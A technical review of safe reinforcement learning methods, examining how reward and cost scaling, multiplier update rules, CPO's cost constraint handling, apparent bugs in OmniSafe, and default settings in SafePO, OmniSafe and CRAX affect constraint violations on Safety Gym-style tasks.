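Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on Safety Gym's Goal task with the Point robot, with a cost limit of 25. Multiplying all rewards by ρ doesn't change the best policy, but λ has to be ρ times as large. The learning dynamics stay the same only if the initial λ and all of the multiplier's learning rates are also scaled by ρ.

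The return, cost and multiplier curves differed greatly. With tenfold rewards, training proceeded as if the multiplier's settings had been ten times smaller, and λ had not reached its full value by the end. The multiplier can therefore fail to compensate for even a constant factor within a training run. In further runs, changing the learning rate and the rewards by the same factor left the dynamics unchanged, as expected from the equations.

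These results also suggest that their program didn't normalize the reward advantages separately, because doing so would have cancelled out the factor of ten before the merging step.

To make the settings independent of the reward scale, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by

$$\beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_C\rVert}.$$

This factor makes the reward and cost parts of the gradient equal in length at λ = 1. The learning curves were then nearly identical across all three reward scales. A version based on KL divergences also worked, but its curves were less uniform.

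The best argument for some form of normalization is that a designer should not have to retune the multiplier after measuring rewards in centimetres instead of metres. Stooke and colleagues suggest that running normalization of rewards and costs could have a similar effect, but they did not test it.

However, the gradient ratio β has a similar weakness to λσ_r/σ_c. The effective multiplier is λβ, and β grows if the cost gradient shrinks as violations become rare. Stooke and colleagues smoothed β over about ten iterations, which dampens sudden changes but not a lasting drift. Normalizing advantages makes λ more comparable across tasks, but its meaning can then drift during training, whereas raw advantages keep it constant.

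### A faster multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' main proposal was a different update rule for λ. The usual rule adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and by then it may be too high. The cost falls below the limit, λ slowly declines, and the cycle can start again. Control engineers call this integral control. The PID rule adds a proportional and a derivative term:

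$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running sum of past excesses, which can't fall below zero, and ∂ is the recent increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the rule reduces to ordinary Lagrangian updating. With $K_P=0.1$ and $K_I=0.001$, an excess of 50 contributes 5 to λ through the proportional term but only 0.05 per update through the integral term. In the experiments, the proportional term was smoothed over about 20 iterations, so λ responded quickly but not immediately.

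On four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced total violations during training for all values of $K_I$ below 0.1. Raising $K_I$ alone also suppressed the oscillations but lowered the return. On one task examined more closely, λ swung between extremes, so the agent often had little opportunity to learn from rewards.

Stooke and colleagues ran all versions of the update rule in the same program, so differences between those versions can be attributed to the rule. Their claimed state-of-the-art results on Safety Gym are harder to attribute to the PID rule because they also used observation normalization, larger hidden layers and a network with memory. None of these are part of the setup that Ray and colleagues describe in the benchmark paper. Stooke and colleagues' table of settings also lists a cost scaling of 1/10. If this factor applies to the cost advantages, a reported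 λ of 1 is an effective multiplier of 0.1.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes adding the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations, found no significant difference in performance between a PID multiplier and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a task with the Car robot, the PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the costliest 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

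### Sensitivity to the multiplier in 2,480 runs

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much results depend on λ and its update rule. They trained OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, where the cost limits the robot's speed. First they held λ fixed at 25 values between 0.1 and 10. Then they compared the best fixed value with gradient and PID updates at two cost limits per task. They used ten seeds per setting, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

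The best λ varied widely between tasks and cost limits. All runs used Stooke and colleagues' gradient ratio, so differences in reward scale alone can't explain the variation. Balancing the gradients makes λ less dependent on units, but doesn't remove the need to adapt λ to the task.

Spoor and colleagues also cite the high variance between seeds as a sign that λ is highly sensitive. That is weaker evidence, because runs with the same λ can differ for many other reasons.

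No method was consistently best across the 16 combinations of task and cost limit. The table shows how often each method had the best result among those whose average cost met the limit, and how often its average cost exceeded the limit. On one task, no method met the limit.

| Multiplier | Best result within the limit | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Gradient updates | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
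| PID updates | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Some of these differences are small. On the Hopper task with a cost limit of 400, PID beat gradient updates by 31 points of return, but the standard deviations were 141 and 160. The gradient method's average cost was never more than 3 above the limit, while PID's cost on the Goal task was 27.5 against a limit of 10.

The weak PID result doesn't refute Stooke and colleagues, because the two studies used very different settings. Spoor and colleagues set both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero, and acknowledge that they tested only this configuration. With these settings, a cost 50 above the limit adds only 0.005 to λ through the proportional term. Even if Stooke and colleagues' cost scaling reduced their proportional term tenfold, it was still at least a hundred times stronger than Spoor and colleagues'.

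The small integral gain may also explain the failure on Goal. An excess of 17.5 raises λ by 0.00175 per update, or by about 3 over all 1,750 updates. The gradient rule, with a learning rate of 0.035, kept the cost at 9.1 on the same task.

In theory, the best fixed λ solves the constrained problem, but this assumes that the objective stays the same throughout training. Here the effective multiplier is λβ, and β changes with the gradients, so the penalty varied even when λ was fixed. This might explain some of the gaps between average cost and the cost limit, such as an average of 4.8 on the Circle task with a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues instead attribute such gaps mainly to smoothing in their estimated curves, and did not run a comparison without the gradient ratio.

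Their curves of return against cost also indicate where an error in the effective multiplier would do the most damage. An agent that maximizes return minus w times cost stops where one more unit of cost brings less than w units of return. On Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond it, so a wide range of penalties leads to a cost near 20. On Button, the curve is nearly straight, so a small change in the penalty can change the cost a lot. A hidden factor of 2 or 4 from normalization could therefore go unnoticed on Circle but cause large violations on Button until λ corrects for it.

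## Cost scaling in the CPO update

In the Lagrangian methods, a wrongly scaled cost advantage changes the effective multiplier, and λ can correct for this over many updates. CPO keeps no multiplier between updates. At each update, it measures how far the cost is from the limit and calculates the policy change needed to respect it. This calculation is correct only if the measured cost and the predicted change in cost have the same units.

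### From the cost of a policy to a step

Achiam and colleagues start from an exact identity. The cost of a new policy π′ differs from that of the current policy π by

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later states discounted. Nobody can sample these states before running the new policy, so CPO uses the states that the current policy visited. Like TRPO's estimate for reward, the resulting cost surrogate is reliable only for small changes to the policy. To guarantee that the new policy meets the limit, the constraint would also need a penalty on the divergence between the two policies. Achiam and colleagues dropped this penalty because it would make the steps very small at discounts near 1, and used TRPO's KL bound instead.

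Linear approximations of both surrogates then give the problem that CPO solves at each update:

$$\max_x\ g^{\mathsf T}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\mathsf T}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\mathsf T}Hx\le\delta .$$

Here x is the change in the policy's weights, g is the gradient of the reward surrogate and b is the gradient of the cost surrogate. H is the matrix written F in the description of TRPO. The excess $c=J_C(\pi)-d$ is positive above the cost limit and negative below it. With $r=g^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}b$, the solution is

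$$x=\frac1\mu\,H^{-1}(g-\nu b),\qquad \nu=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu c+r}{s}\Big).$$

In the CPO update, μ sets the length of the step and ν is the weight on cost for this one update. The reward part of the step changes the predicted cost by r/μ, and the cost part has to remove whatever would still leave the predicted cost above the limit. For example, if the reward part would add 6 units of cost, the cost part has to remove 2 units when the policy starts 4 units below the limit and 10 units when it starts 4 units above.

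### When no step satisfies the limit

Within the KL bound, the largest predicted reduction in cost is $\sqrt{2\delta s}$. If the excess $c$ is larger than that, no permitted step can bring the cost back to the limit. CPO checks this by comparing $c^2/s$ with $2\delta$.

| Current cost | c²/s | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | More than 2δ | Plain TRPO step, because every permitted step stays below the limit |
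| Below the limit | At most 2δ | Solution of the constrained problem |
| Above the limit | At most 2δ | Solution of the constrained problem |
| Above the limit | More than 2δ | Recovery step |

The recovery step is

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b .$$

It ignores reward and goes to the edge of the KL bound in the direction that lowers the predicted cost most.

OmniSafe's CPO code distinguishes the same four cases. It also takes a plain TRPO step if the cost is below the limit and the squared length of b is at most 10⁻⁶. This threshold is absolute, so rescaling the costs changes when the code takes that step.

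### Centring and dividing the cost advantages

As in the Lagrangian methods, centring the cost advantages doesn't change the expected gradient. In a finite batch, it slightly changes the noise in b but adds no systematic error.

Dividing the cost advantages by their standard deviation σ_c is different. It replaces b with b/σ_c but leaves c unchanged, because the program calculates c from the episode costs. The constraint then becomes

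$$b^{\mathsf T}x\le-\sigma_c\,c .$$

When c = 10, the optimization problem should require a cost reduction of 10 units. Instead, it requires a reduction of 5 units if σ_c = 0.5 and 20 units if σ_c = 2.

The division also scales s by 1/σ_c², which multiplies c²/s by σ_c². The table gives an example with c = 10, δ = 0.01 and a KL bound that permits a reduction of at most 15 units.

| σ_c | Reduction required | c²/s, compared with 0.02 | Step | Predicted reduction |
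|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.002 | Constrained solution | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.009 | Constrained solution | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.036 | Recovery | 15 |

In the last row, the program gives up reward for one update even though a step that satisfies the limit exists. σ_c affects whether the program takes the recovery step, but it cancels out of the step itself.

When the cost is below the limit, the same error changes how much the cost may rise. If the cost is 10 units below the limit, the program permits a rise of only 5 when σ_c = 0.5, but a rise of 20 when σ_c = 2, which would put the cost 10 units above the limit.

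Dividing the reward advantages by σ_r, by contrast, does not change the step, because it scales g, μ and ν by the same factor.

### How a scaling error can become a lasting violation

If the linear predictions were exact and the constraint determined every step, each update would multiply the excess cost by 1 − σ_c. At σ_c = 0.5, an excess of 10 would fall to 5, then 2.5, and continue toward zero. Wrong scaling would therefore slow CPO's approach to the limit but wouldn't prevent it.

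But suppose that approximation errors also raise the cost by e units at every update. The excess then follows

$$c_{k+1}=(1-\sigma_c)\,c_k+e$$

and settles at e/σ_c, provided that σ_c is between 0 and 2. With correct scaling, an error of 5 units per update leaves the cost 5 units above the limit. If the program divides by a σ_c of about 0.21, the cost settles about 23 units above it. (In the simplified model of cost advantages used for PPO-Lagrangian, this is the σ_c of a robot with 48 costly steps per 1,000, so the example is consistent with a limit of 25.) This calculation follows from the equations, and no experiment cited here has tested it. It shows that a moderate error of the method can turn into a large violation in a badly scaled program.

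The unsafe steps that Achiam and colleagues saw with κ = 1 provide indirect experimental support. Overestimating b has the same effect as σ_c < 1, because the program calculates a larger reduction than the update achieves.

OmniSafe does not divide cost advantages by their standard deviation, σ_c. Its switch for standardizing them only subtracts their mean, although the code comment describes the same treatment as for reward advantages, which OmniSafe also divides by their standard deviation, σ_r. Turning on standardization for both reward and cost advantages in PPO-Lagrangian therefore gives an effective multiplier of λσ_r. In FSRL, another safe reinforcement learning library, the CPO class normalizes advantages by default. Researchers using it as a baseline may want to check whether this includes dividing the cost advantages by σ_c.

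### Episode totals and per-step averages

A second mismatch can arise even with raw cost advantages, because the excess c describes a whole episode, while a program usually averages the cost surrogate over time steps. For discounted costs, the identity above converts between them with the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 200 at the 2017 discount of 0.995. If the limit applies to a plain sum over an episode, the factor is approximately the episode length, which is 1,000 in Safety Gym. The program can either multiply b by the appropriate factor or divide c by it.

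OmniSafe's CPO code, in the development version of its documentation, subtracts the cost limit from the average episode cost to get c, but takes b from the per-step average. With episodes of 1,000 steps, b is about 1,000 times too small relative to c. If the average episode cost exceeds the limit by 10, the constraint then requires a predicted reduction of about 10,000 costly steps per episode, ten times as many as an episode contains.

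By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, s can't exceed the variance of the raw cost advantages, apart from sampling error. The largest change the program can predict is therefore about $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sigma_c$, or 0.14 if δ = 0.01 and σ_c = 1. With a limit of 25, the program solves the constrained problem only if the average episode cost is between 24.86 and 25.14. At 24 it takes a plain TRPO step, and at 26 it takes a recovery step. Even with σ_c = 5, the range would extend only 0.7 units to either side of the limit.

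With the conversion, the range could extend up to 141 costly steps to either side for σ_c = 1. It would probably be much narrower in practice, because much of the variance in cost advantages is noise that no policy change can exploit. But the program would still solve the constrained problem much more often than without the conversion.

Without the conversion, CPO does little more than switch between maximizing reward when the cost is below the limit and minimizing cost when it is above. It may still keep the average cost near the limit, but it barely uses the constrained step that distinguishes CPO from simpler methods.

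OmniSafe also includes PCPO, introduced in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), which takes a reward step and then corrects it to satisfy the cost constraint. Its implementation uses the same unconverted excess, but the effect is different because the KL bound doesn't limit the correction. With c = 10 and s = 1, the correction is about 70 times as long as the KL bound permits. A line search that shortens the step by a fifth each time needs about 20 reductions to bring it within the bound.

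### A sign error in the closed-form solution

The OmniSafe code also seems to have a bug in the formula for ν. Achiam and colleagues derive the solution for minimizing $g^{\mathsf T}x$ in their appendix, but the update maximizes it. Switching from minimization to maximization replaces g with −g, which reverses the sign of r, so the correct numerator changes from μc − r to μc + r.

OmniSafe uses the gradient that increases reward, but combines it with μc − r. In the earlier example, the reward part of the step adds 6 units of cost and the policy is 4 units above the limit, so for the same μ, the cost part should remove 10 units. The code instead computes 4 − 6 = −2, replaces the negative result with zero, and proposes a step that ignores cost. OmniSafe's PCPO code has the correct plus sign in the corresponding formula, so the minus sign here is unlikely to be deliberate.

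This error rarely matters while the units don't match, because the program seldom reaches the formula. Correcting only the units would make the program use the formula much more often.

### The line search

Like TRPO, CPO shortens a proposed step until it passes a set of checks. Achiam and colleagues call for checks on the sample estimates of the constraints, but their parameter tables do not list the factor by which the step shrinks or the maximum number of attempts.

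OmniSafe tries up to 20 step lengths, each 0.8 times the previous one, so the shortest is 1.4% of the proposed step. FSRL uses the same factor with a default of 10 backtracks, so its shortest step is roughly a tenth of the proposed one. If no length passes, OmniSafe leaves the policy unchanged, and a policy above the cost limit collects another batch of data at the same expected cost.

OmniSafe accepts a step if it passes three checks:

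- The average KL divergence is at most δ.
- The cost surrogate rises by no more than max(−c, 0).
- The reward surrogate doesn't fall. This check applies only if the current cost is below the limit.

The exception in the last check matters because a recovery step usually has to give up reward. An implementation that copied TRPO's line search without this exception would reject many of the steps CPO needs to bring the policy back within the cost limit.

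The second check is weaker than the constraint. When the policy's cost is above the limit, the check requires only that the predicted cost doesn't rise, so it accepts a step that removes 1 unit of a 10-unit excess. Below the limit, it has the same unit mismatch as the rest of the code. If the cost is 1 unit below the limit, the check lets the per-step surrogate rise by 1, which is far more than the KL bound allows in the example above, so the check has no effect.

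With consistent units, the second check would reject some of the proposals that result from the sign error. In the example with the policy 4 units above the limit, the proposed step and shorter versions of it all raise the cost, so the line search would reject them and leave the policy unchanged. If the policy were 4 units below the limit, a step that added 6 units would fail at full length but pass after two reductions, when it would add about 3.8.

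If the KL divergence of a candidate step is infinite or undefined, the code retries without shortening the step. It then tests the same step until it runs out of attempts and discards the update, although a shorter step might have passed. This also looks like a bug, but it should matter only in runs that are already numerically unstable.

The line search affects results even when it works as intended. In an ablation in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, CPO without the line search had more variable rewards, especially for the point mass in the Circle task, but learned to satisfy the constraint slightly faster. The line search probably slows this learning because it usually shortens steps, including those that reduce cost. The experiment used δ = 0.01, and the paper suggests that the difference would be small with a lower δ.

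### Damping and the conjugate gradient solver

CPO needs H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, and approximates them with the conjugate gradient method. Implementations often keep the calculation stable through damping, which adds a small multiple ζ of the identity matrix to H. FSRL's default is ζ = 0.1.

Damping reduces s, and therefore the largest predicted cost reduction that the program allows. If H has an eigenvalue of 0.1 in the direction of b, damping with ζ = 0.1 lowers this reduction by 29%. If the eigenvalue is 0.01, the same damping lowers it by 70%. More damping therefore makes CPO enter recovery when the cost exceeds its limit by a smaller amount, and take shorter steps. However, it doesn't distort the cost constraint. The predicted change $b^{\mathsf T}x$ still equals −c in the constrained solution, because the damped matrix is symmetric and the formulas for r and s remain consistent.

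Stopping the solver too early can distort the constraint. The program calculates r as the product of g with its approximation of H⁻¹b, but the cost change from the actual step depends on the product of b with its approximation of H⁻¹g. The two products are equal when the solutions are exact but may differ after too few iterations, and the step then misses the limit even in the linear approximation. TRPO-Lagrangian doesn't have this problem because it solves for a single combined gradient and doesn't aim for a specific change in cost.

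### How much CPO relies on recovery

In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) tested whether CPO's recovery rule alone could explain its behaviour. They compared CPO with BACKTRACK, a simple baseline that maximizes reward if the latest policy is safe and minimizes cost if it is unsafe, always within a KL bound. The name BACKTRACK refers to these recovery steps, not to a backtracking line search. They also tested their own method, LBPO, which penalizes steps more heavily the closer they get to a safety boundary.

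The experiment used 12 Safety Gym tasks, a cost limit of 25, 20 million time steps and three seeds. None of the safe methods earned much reward on the four tasks with the Doggo robot. The table gives averages over the other eight tasks.

| Method | Share of policies above the limit during training | Final return relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CPO | 0.55 | 0.21 |
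| BACKTRACK | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| LBPO | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Sikchi and colleagues also counted recovery steps in the first 400 updates and found that CPO often took about as many as BACKTRACK. They concluded that recovery is enough to explain CPO's performance.

The per-task results support a weaker conclusion, that the constrained step seems to have made CPO more conservative but considerably reduced its reward. CPO was above the limit less often than BACKTRACK on seven of the eight tasks, but its average return was less than half as high. The share of unsafe policies also doesn't measure the size of the violations. A policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 will exceed the limit in about half of all batches, so a method that follows the limit closely could have a share of 0.55.

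The resemblance between CPO and BACKTRACK could also come from the CPO implementation, since BACKTRACK does by design what CPO does by mistake when c and b have different units. Sikchi and colleagues do not identify the CPO program they used or describe its units, so the recovery counts are not enough to tell whether the resemblance comes from the algorithm or its implementation.

Sikchi and colleagues report CPO results that differ considerably from those in Ray and colleagues' benchmark. They attribute the difference to the starting point, since they first trained a policy to minimize cost and then started every safe method from it. This is plausible, because CPO's theory concerns updates that start from a policy within the cost limit. But they report no CPO runs from a random start, which would have separated the effect of the starting point from other differences between the two studies.

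A smaller experiment gives better evidence of a weakness in CPO itself. An agent moves on a plane for 10 steps, and its distance from the origin counts as both reward and cost. CPO's violations over 100 rounds of training increased quickly as the number of samples for estimating costs fell, while LBPO was less affected. CPO's updates target the limit itself, with no margin for errors in the estimates. Wrong units could make this problem worse, but correcting them would not remove it.

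### Separating the method from the program

Some of CPO's constraint violations clearly come from the method itself. Even a perfect implementation would sometimes exceed the cost limit, and a persistent approximation error could keep it above the limit.

The OmniSafe code shows that an implementation can introduce errors, but these errors don't explain the Safety Gym results. Ray and colleagues used safety-starter-agents, and their CPO kept 78% of PPO's return while its cost stayed far above the limit. An implementation with OmniSafe's units would have responded to such an excess with recovery steps, which ignore reward, so a high return would be surprising. The results fit better with an update that demands too little cost reduction, as happens when σ_c < 1 or b is overestimated. Errors in the CPO method itself would also fit, and the published scores can't distinguish between these explanations,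 so we can't calculate what percentage of the excess cost is due to the implementation.

It would help to compare the predicted change in cost, $b^{\mathsf T}x$ in episode units, with the actual change in the next batch, averaged over many updates. If the actual reductions are consistently half of the predicted ones, changing the units or κ may correct most of the error. If the ratio varies widely between states or stages of training, the approximations are the more likely cause. It would also help to count how often each of the four cases occurs. OmniSafe already logs the case at every update, so a user can check whether a run labelled CPO ever solved the constrained problem.

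## Default settings in SafePO, OmniSafe and CRAX

Researchers who use a library's PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline also use its default settings unless they change them. SafePO and OmniSafe come from largely the same group at Peking University. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both SafePO and Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, runs both the simulated tasks and the training on a GPU.

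### Settings for PPO-Lagrangian

The table combines published settings with details from documentation and code. "Optional" means that OmniSafe has a switch for the detail, and "not listed" means that the published SafePO settings don't include it.

| Detail | SafePO | OmniSafe | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation normalization | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Reward normalization | No | Optional | No, but a fixed scale of 0.1 |
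| Value loss and gradient clipping | Not listed | Gradient clipping optional | Value loss weight of 0.25, no gradient clipping |
| Hidden layers of the policy | 64 and 64 units (256 and 256 for Ant and Doggo) | User setting | Four layers of 32 units |
| Hidden layers of the critics | Same as the policy | User setting | Five layers of 256 units |
| Activation function | Tanh | User setting | Swish |
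| Initial action spread | Not listed | User setting, with actions clipped by the simulator | About 0.7 before tanh squashing |
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.0003 | User setting | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate of the critics | 0.0003 | User setting | 0.0005 |
| Learning-rate annealing | Not listed | Optional | No |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | User setting | 0.3 |

Two papers that use OmniSafe may use different training settings, so naming the library is not enough to reproduce a baseline. The developers' own benchmark, however, used the same parameters for every task, according to *OmniSafe*.

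The figure for CRAX's action spread is calculated from the program's formula for the standard deviation. The policy network outputs a number x for each action, and the program applies the softplus function and adds 0.001, giving ln(1 + eˣ) + 0.001. If an untrained network outputs roughly zero, the standard deviation is about 0.69. Tanh squashing then reduces it to about 0.52, close to the 0.5 that did best on most tasks in Andrychowicz and colleagues' sweep.

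In CRAX, the reward scale may also change how much λ weights cost relative to reward. The published settings list a factor of 0.1 for rewards but none for costs, so at λ = 1, one unit of cost counts as much as 10 raw units of reward unless the program normalizes the two advantages separately. The settings show that advantage normalization is on, but not whether it is done separately.

The multiplier's learning rates are not comparable between libraries either. CRAX uses a rate of 3 and applies it to the excess cost per time step, so exceeding the cost limit by 50 in a 1,000-step episode raises λ by 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 per update. SafePO uses Adam with a rate of 0.035, so a steady excess of any size raises λ by about 0.035 per update.

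SafePO also trains its critics differently depending on the algorithm. The learning rate is 0.0003 for PPO-based methods and 0.001 for TRPO-based ones, including CPO. In each update, the PPO-based methods make up to 40 passes over 20,000 environment steps in minibatches of 64, or up to 12,500 gradient steps. The TRPO-based ones make 10 passes in minibatches of 128, or about 1,560 gradient steps. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each gradient step, so a critic weight can move by up to about 3.8 per update with PPO and 1.6 with TRPO. PPO's limit could fall below TRPO's if its KL limit of 0.02 ends the critics' training early along with the policy's. Differences in results between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO could therefore come partly from how their critics are trained.

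### SafePO's experience with normalization

SafePO's documentation reports that observation normalization consistently improved results in the developers' experiments. Reward normalization did not always help, notably on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks, where a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The example code therefore normalizes observations but not rewards or costs.

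This is useful advice from people who ran many experiments, but the documentation gives no scores, number of seeds or list of algorithms to support it. The documentation also doesn't report the effect on cost, so "better results" could mean a higher return with more violations. The developers name cost normalization as a third influential setting but don't say whether it helped.

The finding on rewards agrees with Andrychowicz and colleagues, who found that value normalization hurt performance on Walker2d without a cost limit. A cost limit is therefore not needed to explain the drop in performance, but it could make the drop worse, because scaling rewards but not costs changes the effective multiplier during training.

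SafePO's finding on observation normalization is more surprising for Hopper, the only task on which Andrychowicz and colleagues did not find it crucial. Without SafePO's numbers, we cannot tell whether the two results conflict or the benefit on Hopper was just small.

### Observation statistics can change the policy

The next three arguments are about implementation details that may have effects particular to problems with a cost limit. The arguments follow from the equations, and the available experiments test them only indirectly, if at all.

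With observation normalization, the policy network receives

$$x=\frac{o-m}{s},$$

where o is the raw observation, and m and s are its running mean and standard deviation. New data change m and s. The robot may then act differently in the same situation, even though the network's weights are the same.

The usual limits on policy changes can miss this shift. SafePO normalizes observations in a wrapper between the environment and the algorithm, so the algorithm receives only normalized observations. When it computes probability ratios or the KL divergence, it compares the old and new weights on the same normalized inputs, so the comparison includes the change in the weights but not in m and s.

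Updating the running mean of the observations can shift the policy substantially early in training. For a single action with standard deviation σ, moving the mean action by Δμ gives a KL divergence of Δμ²/(2σ²). Suppose the average observation in the tenth batch is one standard deviation from the running mean. The batch makes up a tenth of all data so far, so the running mean moves by about 0.1 standard deviations. If the mean action changes by 1 for each standard deviation of change in the observation and σ = 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.02, twice the bound that SafePO uses for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. By the hundredth batch, the same difference gives a divergence of only 0.0002.

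Changes in the normalization statistics affect rare observations more, and these observations may matter most under a cost limit. Suppose a sensor reads 1 next to a hazard and 0 elsewhere. If the robot has spent 1% of its recorded steps next to hazards, the normalized reading there is about 10. If the share rises to 4%, the reading falls to about 5. A network that learned to turn away at a reading of 10 may then turn less sharply.

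In CPO, this shift would increase the error in the predicted change in cost. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian can correct a lasting effect by adjusting λ, but with a delay. A researcher could measure the shift by feeding the same raw observations to the policy before and after each update of the statistics. Freezing the statistics after an initial period would show whether the shift affects violations. Experience with SafePO suggests that normalization helps overall, but doesn't show whether fixed statistics would work better than ones that keep updating.

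### Initial action spread and early costs

In the first updates, the cost depends mostly on the untrained policy. The multiplier λ starts at 0.001 in SafePO and at 0 in CRAX, so it hardly discourages unsafe actions. If the network's mean action is near zero, the initial standard deviation largely determines how the robot moves.

If the robot's movement is proportional to its motor commands and each command is independent of the last, its typical distance from the starting point after n steps is proportional to √n times the standard deviation of the commands. When the simulator clips commands to between −1 and 1, an initial standard deviation of 1 becomes 0.72, and 0.5 becomes 0.48. Halving the initial standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces this distance by about a third.

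Whether this lowers the cost depends on the task. In a navigation task, a robot that stays near its starting point may encounter fewer hazards, but it will also find fewer goals. If it starts inside a hazard, moving less may keep it there longer. In a velocity task, random motor commands may rarely push the robot over the speed limit, so the spread may hardly affect early costs.

The effect on the average cost over training also depends on the length of the run. If a larger spread adds 25 costly steps per episode over the first 200 episodes, the robot takes 5,000 extra costly steps. With 1,000 steps per episode, this raises the average cost per episode by 0.5 in a run of 10 million steps and by 5 in a run of one million.

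Tomilin and colleagues trained CRAX's and OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task for 2 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds. The return started near −10 in CRAX and −175 in OmniSafe, but the difference disappeared as training progressed. They attribute the initial difference to the penalty for large motor commands. CRAX squashes its actions before the environment computes the penalty, while OmniSafe passes on unbounded actions, which the simulator clips only after the penalty is computed.

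CRAX also exceeded the cost limit by less than OmniSafe during training, but this difference can't be attributed to the initial spread alone, because the two programs also differ in their networks, optimizer settings and contact physics. Both finished with a return near 3,000 and a cost fluctuating around 25, though CRAX reached this return after about 1 million steps and OmniSafe after 1.9 million.

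### Annealing only the policy's learning rate

The Lagrangian problem contains a maximization over policies inside a minimization over λ. Updating λ from the current cost therefore works best if the policy adapts faster than λ changes. Otherwise, λ keeps rising in response to violations that an earlier increase would have corrected once the policy adapted.

Annealing only the policy's learning rate gradually weakens this condition. In a run of 500 updates with a linear schedule, the policy's learning rate after 450 updates is a tenth of its initial value, and the last 50 updates contribute only 1% of the sum of all learning rates. With SafePO's multiplier settings, λ could still change by about 1.75 during those 50 updates. The λ printed at the end of training would then differ from the one that shaped the policy.

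A simple model shows how the cost could also start to oscillate. Let c be the excess cost, and suppose the policy moves a fraction p of the way to its preferred excess, a − bλ, at every update:

$$c_{k+1}=c_k+p\,(a-b\lambda_k-c_k),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,c_k .$$

The system oscillates if p < 4bη. With b = 50 and η = 0.001, this threshold is 0.2, so at p = 0.3 the cost settles without oscillating. If annealing reduces p to 0.03 and η stays fixed, the cost swings around the limit with a period of about 170 updates. A run that ends before completing a cycle may finish above or below the limit.

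Annealing η in proportion to p keeps the ratio constant and avoids this source of oscillation. But it doesn't help a policy that still exceeds the limit late in training, because both the policy and λ change too slowly to correct the excess. TRPO-Lagrangian has no learning rate for its policy step, so annealing doesn't shrink that step unless the program also lowers δ. Turning on annealing for a whole library could therefore change the comparison between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

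An experiment with CRAX suggests that a tenfold change in the policy's learning rate has little effect on the final cost. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001, using three seeds per setting on each of three tasks. The final cost was between 23.8 and 25.6 in every case. Raising the multiplier's learning rate from 3 to 30 also left the cost near 25 on two tasks, but gave 28.3 on the third, Reach, in which a robot arm must reach a target. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy's learning rate falls to zero during training, because all the rates were constant.

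### Clipping range and the ranking in CRAX

CRAX's developers took their PPO settings from Brax, where the settings had been chosen for walking tasks without a cost limit. With these defaults, Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. They used ten seeds and trained for 500 million steps per run.

PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost below 25 in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but it had the highest return among the safe methods in only two of the 24. P3O, which uses an adaptive penalty, had the highest return in eight, and FOCOPS, which constrains both the cost and the size of policy updates, in six.

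One of PPO-Lagrangian's two wins depended on the strict cost limit. On the easiest version of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS had a higher return of 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 disqualified it.

Tomilin and colleagues then varied the shared PPO settings on three tasks. The table shows the results for the easiest version of Push, after 300 million steps with three seeds.

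| Method | Clipping range ε | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.3 (default) | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.2 | 74.7 | 25.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| FOCOPS (default settings) | None | 50.3 | 24.2 |

FOCOPS had twice the return of PPO-Lagrangian with the default clipping range, but PPO-Lagrangian would have been well ahead with SafePO's default of 0.2. Three seeds leave considerable uncertainty, but a threefold increase is hard to explain by chance alone. Tuning FOCOPS narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate sweep with 500 million steps, FOCOPS's best return on Push was 71.2.

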